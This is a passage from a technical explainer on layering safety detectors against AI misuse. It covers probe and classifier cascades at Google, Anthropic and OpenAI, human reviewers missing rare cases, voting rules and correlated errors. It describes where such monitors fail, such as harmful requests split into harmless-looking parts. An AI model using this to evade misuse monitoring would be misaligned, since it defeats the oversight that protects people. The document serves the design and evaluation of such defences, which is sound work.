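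Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could use the language model on less than 10% of prompts and still miss fewer attacks than the language model did when it judged every prompt. This would be impossible under a strict AND rule, where a sequence can never miss fewer cases than its second test. It is possible with an upper threshold because the probe catches some attacks that the language model would have let through. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, one version had a lower error (a weighted combination of false positives and misses) than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, but the cascade figures come from test sets and don't show how that live system performs.

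### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic have published traffic figures for a cascade on real exchanges. They started with a single classifier that examined every exchange, reading the prompt and response together. It was more robust than the company's previous pair of classifiers, which judged prompts and responses separately, but it cost 50% more to run. Two later versions put a cheaper detector in front.

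| System | Computing cost, with the previous pair as 100 | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade with a small language model as the screen | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe as the screen | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The formula for average compute explains most of the last two steps. In the first cascade, the screen was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute each time it runs, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units. The screen accounts for about 77% of that, the share Cunningham and colleagues report, so reducing the second stage's compute would have saved very little.

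They replaced it with a probe. They estimate that, for Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. With a screen that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, average compute falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of what it was, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction they measured. Compared with the single exchange classifier, compute falls by a factor of about 40. A more efficient second-stage classifier had already cut it by a factor of 3 before any screening, so the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 14.

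The traffic figures come from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the system in the background on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the running example's volume, the probe would escalate 550,000 exchanges a day and the system would refuse 5,000, so the second stage would clear more than 99% of what reached it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so its flags need that second check.

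This system also departs from a pure AND rule, because its final score is a weighted average of both detectors, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the second-stage classifier. A very high probe score can therefore lead to a refusal even when the classifier's score is inconclusive. The first threshold still works as it would in an AND rule, since the system can refuse only exchanges that the probe has escalated.

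### OpenAI's screen for topics

OpenAI's monitor for misuse of GPT-6 Astra also has two tiers. The first uses fast classifiers to detect whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful. If any classifier flags the message, the system escalates it to a language model trained to reason about safety policy. That model places the response in a taxonomy of threats, and the monitor blocks responses in the high-risk categories. The first-tier classifiers thus follow the OR rule, which makes the screen less likely to miss a relevant message, and the two tiers together follow the AND rule.

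A screen for topics will probably have high sensitivity, because recognising that a conversation is about viruses is easier than recognising that someone plans to misuse one. But it also escalates conversations with biology students and security engineers, so the second tier alone must separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. Many of those legitimate requests are hard negatives, so a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic would greatly underestimate the second tier's rate on them.

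OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate results for each tier of an earlier, biology-only version. The topic classifier recognised 96.0% of biology conversations, and 73.7% of its flags were correct. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the content it was meant to catch, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. If 96.0% and 83.8% were the sensitivities of two independent tests, the pair in series would catch about 80%. This estimate is rough because the first figure covers biology in general, while the second comes from a deliberately hard set that included attacks an older monitor had missed.

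The precision of 64.7% also doesn't carry over to live traffic, because it depends on the share of violations in the test set. If half the cases had been violations, the precision and recall would imply that the monitor flagged about 46% of acceptable cases, and a flag would multiply the odds of a violation by less than 2. With a smaller share of violations, the implied false-positive rate would be lower. OpenAI had tuned both tiers for high recall and accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate uses.

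The most useful figure for a serial stack is its end-to-end sensitivity, because it includes the misses of every tier and requires no assumption about independence. In the system card for the GPT-5.6 models, which preceded Astra and used the same two-tier design, OpenAI reported an end-to-end recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. These figures again come from difficult test cases, some drawn from real traffic and some synthetic. About one in five of the cybersecurity cases got past the stack, so the model's own refusals or later action against accounts would have to catch them. OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate with these figures, and without one, readers cannot work out how many legitimate users the monitor blocks or how likely a blocked response is to be harmful.

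### The human reviewer as the last test

At OpenAI, accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person. A human reviewer is another detector, with a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, so their judgement can be wrong. Unlike software, reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases, and their sensitivity depends on how often they see a harmful one.

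In the three-stage example, reviewers receive 590 exchanges a day. At two minutes each, this is about 20 hours of work, enough for two to three full-time staff. If reviewers only have time for 300 and choose them at random, about half of the harmful exchanges in the queue go unread, and the stack catches 41 a day instead of 81. Reading the exchanges with the highest classifier scores first would recover some of the missed ones. A developer who measured the reviewers' sensitivity only on the exchanges they had read would still get 90%, and so would not notice the loss.

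Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity most closely in visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects on cluttered backgrounds, in a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

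Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their previous answer, and the effect of rarity disappeared. This suggested that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the button for "nothing there". Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, still found the effect with more complicated images resembling baggage X-rays. So slips explain some of the misses, mostly in easy searches.

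The effect also appears among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

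Most of this research used images, whereas reviewers of AI exchanges mostly read text. *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested a more similar task, in which people handled email that included occasional attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. None of these studies tested people who review chatbot conversations, so the size of the effect on them is unknown, but there is little reason to think they would be unaffected.

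If reviewers miss more harmful exchanges when these make up a smaller share of the queue, the second stage protects their sensitivity as well as their time. In the example, about 15% of the queue is harmful. Suppose the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless exchanges it examined instead of 0.1%. The queue would grow to about 5,100 exchanges a day, of which fewer than 2% would be harmful. If reviewers then missed 30% of the harmful exchanges instead of 10%, the stack would catch 63 a day instead of 81, even though neither automated stage had lost sensitivity. The AND formula doesn't capture this effect because it uses a fixed sensitivity for each detector.

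Wolfe and colleagues (2007) examined the cause in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. In effect, they had moved to a stricter threshold on the same ROC curve, with more misses and fewer false alarms. Several attempts to change this failed, but it helped to interrupt the search with short practice periods in which targets were common and people learned at once whether each answer was right. A developer could similarly give reviewers regular short batches of known cases, many of them harmful, with immediate feedback.

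## Parallel testing and combined scores

Under parallel testing, a detector can catch harmful exchanges that another detector missed, which later stages of a serial stack cannot do. Adding a detector in parallel therefore never lowers the stack's sensitivity, but it does add false flags, which people tend to leave out when they argue for stacking detectors.

### Why miss rates multiply and false alarms add

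The reasoning is the same as for the AND rule, except that the chances of a pass multiply instead of the chances of a flag. If two detectors with miss rates m₁ and m₂ err independently among harmful exchanges, both pass a harmful exchange with probability m₁ × m₂. The stack leaves a harmless exchange alone only if both detectors pass it, which has probability (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) if they also err independently there. For n detectors,

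joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

When the individual false-positive rates are small, the stack's rate is close to their sum. It is slightly lower because some harmless exchanges set off more than one detector but count only once in the stack's rate.

Suppose each detector has a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and runs on the 10 million daily exchanges of the running example.

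| Detectors under the OR rule | Joint miss rate | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges missed a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 1 | 198,998 | 1 in 2,011 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.97% | 0.1 | 297,007 | 1 in 2,974 |

The column of miss rates shows the usual argument for defence in depth, the practice of using several safeguards against the same threat. Even if nobody knows how to build a detector that misses only 1 harmful exchange in 1,000, three that each miss 1 in 10 seem to reach that rate together. Each new layer divides the misses by ten, while the false alarms only grow by addition. The argument depends heavily on independence, since detectors that tend to miss the same exchanges can have a joint miss rate far above the product of their individual rates.

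It also leaves out the tripling of false flags. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives a small example using "canary" classifiers, which raise an alarm when conditions shift for a deployed safety classifier. The best single canary detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair under the OR rule detected 48, and adding a third canary detected no more. The canaries kept their original thresholds, so the larger groups could also raise more false alarms. The combined false-alarm rate lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of the individual rates, whatever the dependence between detectors.

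To keep the total false-positive rate within α, a developer can hold each of k detectors to α/k, or to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k) if their false alarms are independent. With three detectors and a 1% total, these limits are 0.333% and 0.334%. Assuming independence therefore barely changes the limits, but whether the detectors' misses are independent greatly affects the combined miss rate.

### Comparing at the same false-positive rate

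Loosening any detector's threshold makes it catch more. A stack of detectors therefore needs to beat its best single member at the same total false-positive rate, and comparing it with that member at its original threshold proves little.

In an invented example, detector A catches 80% of harmful exchanges at a 1% false-positive rate, and its ROC curve passes through 87% at 2% and 91% at 3%. Detector B catches 30% of harmful exchanges at a 2% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of A's.

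| Arrangement | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, original threshold | 80% | 1% |
| A or B | 86% | 2.98% |
| A alone, looser threshold | 91% | 3% |

Adding B raises the share of harmful exchanges caught by six percentage points, but loosening A would have raised it by eleven for almost the same number of false flags. B's flags are informative, with a likelihood ratio of 15. But A has already caught 80 of every 100 harmful exchanges, so B can find only 6 of the remaining 20, and nearly all of its false flags are new. If B were as good as A and still independent of it, the pair would catch 96% of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 1.99%, compared with 87% for A alone at 2%.

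Some of the three-detector stack's apparent gain also comes from flagging more exchanges. Suppose each detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless exchanges and one for harmful ones. A detector that catches 90% of harmful exchanges at a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 96% at the stack's 2.97%. Lowering one detector's threshold would therefore catch nearly 6 of the 9.9 additional harmful exchanges a day that the two extra detectors seem to catch.

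Medical data contain similar cases. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) compares three prostate cancer tests and their combinations, assuming independent errors. Acting on a positive result from either a blood marker called hK2 or an ultrasound scan would catch 92% of cancers but clear only 27% of healthy men. A different blood test alone catches 91% and clears 40%. Anyone comparing only sensitivities would choose the pair because it catches one percentage point more of the cancers.

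Etzioni, Kooperberg and colleagues (2003), in *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer*, made the comparison across the whole ROC curve. They used stored blood from 429 men who later developed prostate cancer and 1,640 who did not. The standard test measures a protein called PSA, and they considered AND-OR rules that also used the share of PSA not bound to other proteins. They searched for the best rule for each relative weight of false positives and misses, and used these rules to form the curve. Adding the second measure raised the area under the curve only from 0.747 to 0.752, a difference that could easily be chance. The combination looked more useful at the low false-positive rates that matter when harm is rare. The standard PSA cut-off caught 33.6% of cases with a false-positive rate of 9.5%, while one combined rule caught 34.3% with a rate of 5.9%.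 They did not test that difference separately for significance.

### Rules between AND and OR

A k-of-n rule acts when at least k of n detectors flag a case. The OR rule is 1 of n, the AND rule is n of n, and the majority rule requires more than half. If the detectors are independent and each flags a case with probability p, the probability that at least k do is the sum, for j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

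where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors from n. Setting p to the sensitivity gives the stack's sensitivity, and setting it to the false-positive rate gives the stack's false-positive rate. For the same three detectors, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate each:

| Flags required | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges missed a day | False flags a day |
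|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (OR) | 99.9% | 2.97% | 0.1 | 297,007 |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 97.2% | 0.03% | 2.8 | 2,980 |
| 3 of 3 (AND) | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 27.1 | 10 |

The majority rule has lower false-positive and false-negative rates than a single detector, whereas neither the OR rule nor the AND rule can lower both at fixed thresholds. It requires more detector runs than a cascade because two detectors must examine every item. The third is needed only when those two disagree, which here is about 2% of the time.

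The best rule depends on how many false flags are as bad as one miss. Moving from AND to majority adds about 120 false flags for each extra harmful exchange caught, and moving from majority to OR adds about 109,000. With the weights Google DeepMind used for its probe, one miss in the running example counts as much as about 10,000 false flags, so majority would be the best of the three rules. The OR rule makes sense if a single miss could be catastrophic or if a flag only triggers something minor, such as a second automated check.

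Böttcher and Felder found a similar progression for colorectal cancer, this time counting the costs of testing. For a person with a 2% chance of the disease, a single cheap stool test was best if the benefit of treating a real case was more than 20 times the harm of treating a healthy person. At ratios between about 2.3 and 20, it was better to require a second positive stool test. Below that, a colonoscopy had to be positive as well.

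A majority is often a poor choice of quorum, the share of detectors that must flag a case. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that the quorum should lie between the detectors' false-positive rate and their sensitivity. In a large group of independent detectors, the share that flags a harmful case will be close to their sensitivity, and the share that flags a harmless one will be close to their false-positive rate. Any quorum between these two rates separates the cases, but a majority may fall outside that range. Ten independent detectors with 40% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would catch only 17% of harmful cases if six had to agree. If two were enough, they would catch 95%, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Detectors with strict thresholds may well have sensitivities this low, so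 requiring a majority could be worse than using any one of them alone.

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested quorums on real errors, using 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. They drew groups at random, chose the quorum using half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half. On average, one radiologist caught 76.2% of cancers and recalled 33.6% of women without cancer. Groups of five caught 86.1% of cancers at a similar false-positive rate. A stricter quorum instead lowered the false-positive rate to 22.6% at a similar sensitivity.

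One of the two error rates stayed roughly fixed each time, so these gains did not come from trading one kind of error for the other. They are smaller than they would be if the readers' errors were independent, probably because many radiologists found the same films difficult. A majority vote of five independent readers with the average error rates would catch about 91% of cancers and recall only 21% of healthy women.

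AI detectors can use a quorum internally too. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes AEGIS, a detector for instructions that an attacker has planted in material a model reads. In one mode, AEGIS takes a verdict from each of several layers of a neural network and flags the input if enough of them agree. If each of n layers wrongly flags at most a share β of harmless inputs, and the quorum q is higher than β, the overall false-positive rate is at most

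exp(−2n(q − β)²)

With β at 10% and q at 50%, 36 layers would bring this bound down to about 1 in 100,000. The proof assumes that non-adjacent layers err approximately independently. This is doubtful because layers in a network build on the output of earlier ones, so the real rate could be well above the bound.

### The best rule for three Covid tests

Counting flags treats all detectors alike, which wastes information if some are better than others. Böttcher and colleagues (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025) considered every way of combining three Covid antigen tests. Three tests can give eight patterns of results, and a rule classes each pattern as positive or negative, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. For four tests there are 65,536. An algorithm calculated each rule's error rates, assuming independence, and kept the rules on the outer edge of the ROC plot.

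Abbott's test had 74.8% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity, Innova's had 68.1% and 99.0%, and Siemens's had 68.7% and 100%. Apart from calling everyone positive or everyone negative, only four rules were on the edge. Ranking the patterns of results by likelihood ratio and adding them to the positive side one at a time gives the same four rules.

| Pattern added | Its likelihood ratio | Resulting rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
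|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens positive, whatever the others | Unlimited | Siemens alone | 68.7% | 0% |
| Only Abbott and Innova positive | About 5,300 | Siemens, or both others | 84.6% | 0.003% |
| Only Abbott positive | 25 | Abbott or Siemens | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Only Innova positive | 5.4 | Any of the three | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The majority rule is not in the table because it ignores a positive Siemens result when the other two results are negative. It would catch only 79% of infections at the same 0.003% false-positive rate as the table's second rule.

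These results are uncertain, partly because the 95% confidence interval for Siemens's specificity runs from 98% to 100%. If the specificity were 98%, a positive result from Siemens alone would have a likelihood ratio of about 3, the lowest of any pattern with a positive result. Böttcher and colleagues also caution that the tests may not be independent. If they are not, the individual error rates guarantee only that the OR rule catches at least 74.8% of infections, the share caught by the best single test.

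### Why scores can beat verdicts

A verdict does not show how high the score was. Under the OR rule, an exchange that scores just below all three thresholds passes, even though three near misses may be stronger evidence of harm than one marginal flag. A stack that combines the scores instead of the verdicts can use this evidence.

The best way to combine the detectors' scores is to extend the ranking of patterns to combinations of scores. Each combination is ranked by its joint likelihood ratio, which is its probability among harmful exchanges divided by its probability among harmless ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933), flagging every exchange whose ratio is above a threshold gives the highest possible sensitivity for the resulting false-positive rate.

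The proof divides the possible combinations of scores into small cells. Flagging a cell catches some share of the harmful exchanges and adds to the false-positive rate. The best rule first flags the cells that catch the most harmful exchanges relative to the false positives they add, and continues until it reaches the false-positive limit. Any other rule with the same limit must replace some of these cells with ones that have a lower ratio, so it catches no more harmful exchanges and usually fewer.

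McIntosh and Pepe (2002) showed in *Combining several screening tests* that ranking patients by their risk score, the probability of disease given all the test results, gives the highest possible ROC curve at every point. By Bayes' rule, this probability rises with the likelihood ratio, so both put patients in the same order. A different base rate changes each patient's probability but not the order.

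If the detectors are independent among harmful exchanges and among harmless ones, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the best combined score is the sum of the logarithms of those ratios. The next table shows results for the three earlier detectors with bell-curve scores, with thresholds set so that every arrangement has a total false-positive rate of 1%.

| Arrangement | False-positive rate of each detector | Harmful exchanges missed a day |
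|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 10 |
| AND rule | 21.5% | 0.7 |
| OR rule | 0.33% | 0.6 |
| Majority rule | 5.9% | 0.1 |
| Sum of the three scores | Not applicable | 0.004 |

At fixed thresholds, the AND rule missed 27 harmful exchanges a day and the OR rule missed 0.1. With the same budget, they miss almost the same number, so most of that difference came from how much each rule flagged. Summing the scores works far better than any of the verdict-based rules. No real stack would reach 0.004, because real scores don't follow perfect bell curves and real detectors aren't independent. But by the lemma, no rule based on verdicts can beat the true joint likelihood ratio.

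Calculating this ratio requires the joint distribution of the scores, among harmful exchanges and among harmless ones, which each detector's own ROC curve does not provide. A developer who divided each of three scores into ten bands would have 1,000 combinations to estimate, with only 100 harmful exchanges a day in the running example, many of them never identified. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) applies the lemma to deciding when a classifier should decline to answer, and approximates the ratio because the true one is not accessible in practice.

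McIntosh and Pepe propose fitting a regression that predicts disease from all the scores, which yields suitable weights, at least in large samples. With three detectors, a simple logistic regression estimates only three weights and a constant. If the regression fits poorly, the weights are no longer guaranteed to be suitable, and a single weighted sum cannot represent every way the scores interact. Etzioni and colleagues also note that clinicians prefer AND-OR rules because they are simple and easy to interpret. A reviewer who has to explain why an account was closed might prefer them for the same reasons.

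### Averaging a probe with a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested combined scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get Anthropic's models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of their three detectors was a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected. The other two were separate language models that read the exchange, a small one and an extra-small one about a third the size. For each pair of detectors, they took a weighted average of the logits, which are scores on a log-odds scale.

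Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier let through the fewest successful attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers brought only a modest gain. Cunningham and colleagues set every detector and every pair to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, so the first pair's advantage did not come from flagging more of that traffic. It may still have flagged more harmless scientific requests, as the probe did on its own.

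Choosing the weights that worked best on the test set itself inflated the scores of all the pairs. This probably matters little for the winning pair, because equal weights did almost as well.

Their explanation is that the probe adds information the classifiers lack. On the attack exchanges, the small classifier's scores had a lower Spearman rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the extra-small classifier's. This correlation measures how similarly two detectors order the same cases. The explanation is plausible, since the probe reads the protected model's activations while both classifiers are separate models working from the text. But the probe was also a better detector than the extra-small classifier, so the small classifier would probably have gained more from being paired with the probe even if the correlations had been equal. A rank correlation over all attacks also gives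 little indication of whether two detectors miss the same attacks.

The pair need not use much more computing than the probe alone. On the same set of attacks, a cascade that screens with the probe could be more robust than running the small classifier on everything, and use about a hundredth of the computing.

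## How correlated errors change the arithmetic

The combined error rates calculated so far assume that the detectors err independently. Epidemiologists and software engineers have worked out how much the results change when detectors share errors.

### Two separate correlations

Two detectors are conditionally dependent if, among cases that are all harmful or all harmless, one detector's verdict changes the probability of the other's. The definition is restricted to one group at a time because two good detectors agree on most mixed traffic simply because both are usually right. Their agreement is a problem only when they are wrong about the same exchanges.

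A developer has to measure the dependence between detectors separately for harmful and harmless exchanges, since the two values can differ. In the running example, 99.999% of exchanges are harmless, so a correlation measured over all traffic mostly reflects shared false flags and contains almost no information about shared misses.

Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate this with 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The correlation between the two results was 0.67 among the 10 patients with cancer and 0.48 among the rest. The first test caught 9 of the 10 cancers. If errors were independent, acting on a positive result from either test would be expected to catch 99% of cancers, but the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the pair caught only 9. Dependence helped among patients without cancer, where the pair cleared 86.4% rather than the 81.1% expected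 with independent errors. With only 10 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the pair's sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%.

Different tests can also share errors in one group but not in the other. In *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* (2017), Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues tested 1,197 ewes for a chronic intestinal infection, using two blood tests for antibodies and a test for bacterial DNA in faeces. In the best-fitting statistical model, only the two blood tests had correlated results among infected animals, but all three tests did among uninfected ones. By contrast, the blood tests in the livestock data from *Log-linear and logistic modeling of dependence among diagnostic tests* (2000) were moderately to highly dependent in sensitivity (among infected animals), but only sometimes dependent in specificity (among uninfected ones).

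### The formulas with dependence included

The covariance c between two detectors' verdicts on harmful exchanges is the probability that both flag a harmful exchange minus the product of their sensitivities, s₁ × s₂. The joint miss rate exceeds the product of the individual miss rates by the same c. Each detector's sensitivity is fixed, so if both flag more exchanges together, each flags fewer alone, and the share that neither flags rises by the same amount. Vacek derived these relations in 1985, and Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) set them out for patients with and without the disease in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*.

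With d as the covariance among harmless exchanges, the AND rule (serial testing) gives

sensitivity = s₁ × s₂ + c

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ + d

and the OR rule (parallel testing) gives

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + c

false-positive rate = f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂ − d

Covariances are hard to interpret because their possible size depends on the error rates. Statisticians therefore often convert them to the phi coefficient (φ), the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no results. In terms of phi,

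joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

For two detectors that each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, the square root is 9%. If phi is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 1% + 0.4 × 9% = 4.6%. In the running example, the pair misses 4.6 harmful exchanges a day, compared with 1 if their errors were independent.

The table also gives each detector a 1% false-positive rate and assumes, for simplicity, that phi is 0.4 among harmless exchanges too.

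| | Independent | Phi of 0.4 in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| AND rule: sensitivity | 81% | 84.6% |
| AND rule: false flags a day | 1,000 | 40,600 |
| OR rule: sensitivity | 99% | 95.4% |
| OR rule: false flags a day | 198,998 | 159,398 |

Positive dependence lowers the OR rule's sensitivity because a second detector helps only with harmful exchanges the first missed, and it is more likely to miss those too. Pokharel and colleagues describe this effect as a change in the second test's sensitivity. In this example, the second detector catches 90% of harmful exchanges overall, but only 54% of those the first missed and 94% of those the first flagged. The higher rate among flagged exchanges raises the AND rule's sensitivity, because that rule requires both detectors to flag an exchange.

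Under the AND rule, the danger is that detectors wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges. Here, that correlation produces about 40 times as many false flags as independence predicts. About 1 flag in 13 would be correct if the detectors were independent, but with a phi of 0.4 only about 1 in 480 is. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) give the general rule in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*. Positive dependence in sensitivity hurts parallel testing, and positive dependence in specificity hurts serial testing. The developer of a cascade should therefore check above all whether its stages wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges. If each layer can block an exchange on its own, the developer should check whether the layers miss the same harmful ones.

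### Why a modest phi can mean complete overlap

A correlation of 0.4 sounds moderate because correlations run up to 1. But phi can reach 1 only if both detectors have the same miss rate. Two detectors can't miss more exchanges together than the better one misses alone, so the joint miss rate is at most the smaller of m₁ and m₂. Dendukuri and Joseph give the equivalent limit on the covariance. If m₁ is the smaller miss rate, substituting this limit into the formula gives

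largest φ = √(m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁)))

In the stool-test data, the first test missed 1 cancer in 10 and the second missed 2 in 10, including every cancer the first missed. Phi was therefore 0.67, the largest value possible with those miss rates.

The limit can be far lower. If one detector misses 1% of harmful exchanges and another misses 30%, phi cannot exceed 0.15. A developer who measured 0.15 might conclude that the two were nearly independent, even though the weaker detector would add nothing under the OR rule. It is safer to report the share of the stronger detector's misses that the weaker one catches, which would be zero here.

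Detectors' misses can also be negatively correlated. Two detectors with 10% miss rates have a phi of −0.11 if they never miss the same exchange. Böttcher and colleagues give a likely medical example. A PCR test detects the Covid virus itself, while an antibody test detects a response that can take weeks to develop, by which time the virus may have gone. Each test can catch infections at a stage when the other would miss them.

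### Why separately built detectors fail together

Detectors can have correlated misses just because some cases are harder than others, even if they share no code and the teams that build them have no contact. Dendukuri and Joseph mention stool examinations for parasites, which work better in severe infections because there are more parasites to find. If a second test also works better in severe infections, both will tend to miss the mild ones.

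*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved the general result for computer programs. When the argument is applied to detectors, each harmful exchange x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a detector chosen at random from all those developers might build would miss it. The average miss rate of a single detector is the average difficulty, E[θ]. If two detectors are chosen independently, the probability that both miss x is θ(x)², so their joint miss rate averaged over all harmful exchanges is E[θ²].

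The variance of a quantity equals the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Therefore

joint miss rate = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Assuming independence gives only the first term and leaves out the variance. The variance is zero if every harmful exchange is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so detectors built in isolation will on average miss the same exchanges more often than the product predicts. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under the other. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

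This result is an average over all the pairs of detectors that developers might have built, so one particular pair could still miss entirely different exchanges. The result also implies that a low miss rate is no evidence of independence, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies from one exchange to another.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much variation in input difficulty could weaken majority voting among several versions of a program. In one hypothetical population of versions, 98.98% of inputs caused no failures, and even the hardest inputs caused only 10% of versions to fail. A majority vote of five versions cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the 5 needed under independence.

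Adding voters can also make majority voting less reliable. If more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, a larger group is more likely to fail on it. In one of their examples, seven versions worked best, and larger groups did slightly worse. The OR rule avoids this problem because a single correct flag is enough, but it cannot reduce the joint miss rate below the share of harmful cases that every available detector would miss.

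### Five per cent that nobody can detect

A simple mixture shows how much such cases matter. Suppose 5% of harmful exchanges are invisible to every detector, and each detector misses the other 95% only 5% of the time, independently of the rest. For n detectors under the OR rule,

joint miss rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05ⁿ

| Detectors | Harmful exchanges missed a day | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|
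| 1 | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 5.01 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.0009 |

Five detectors together would miss five harmful exchanges a day. A developer who multiplied their individual miss rates of 9.75% would expect them to miss fewer than 1 harmful exchange in 100,000, or about one every three years. The second detector catches nearly all the misses that further detectors could catch, so the other three add false flags for almost no benefit.

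The invisible 5% might be requests that are each harmless but form part of a harmful project. A medical equivalent is a person infected too recently for any blood test to detect the infection. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) identifies this kind of split as the worst case for pairs of tests, because a hidden two-valued trait with a very strong effect on both tests produces the largest possible covariance.

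Phi between any two detectors in the mixture is 0.49, but phi alone doesn't determine what five detectors will miss. If difficulty varied smoothly according to a beta distribution with the same mean and variance, any two detectors would still both miss 5.24%, but all five would miss about 2.2% instead of 5%, and adding more detectors would keep helping. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together. To find out what a five-detector stack misses, a developer has to test all five on the same harmful exchanges.

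### The Knight-Leveson experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote decides between the versions' outputs. The idea dates from 1978. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again now that language models have made extra versions easy to write.

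For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, which differed for each program so that they would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

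Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was correct on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Phi for this pair is 0.59, the maximum possible given their unequal failure rates.

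Some of the shared faults were ordinary gaps in understanding. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did. Experience did not prevent shared faults, since the most experienced real-time programmer's version had several in common with others.

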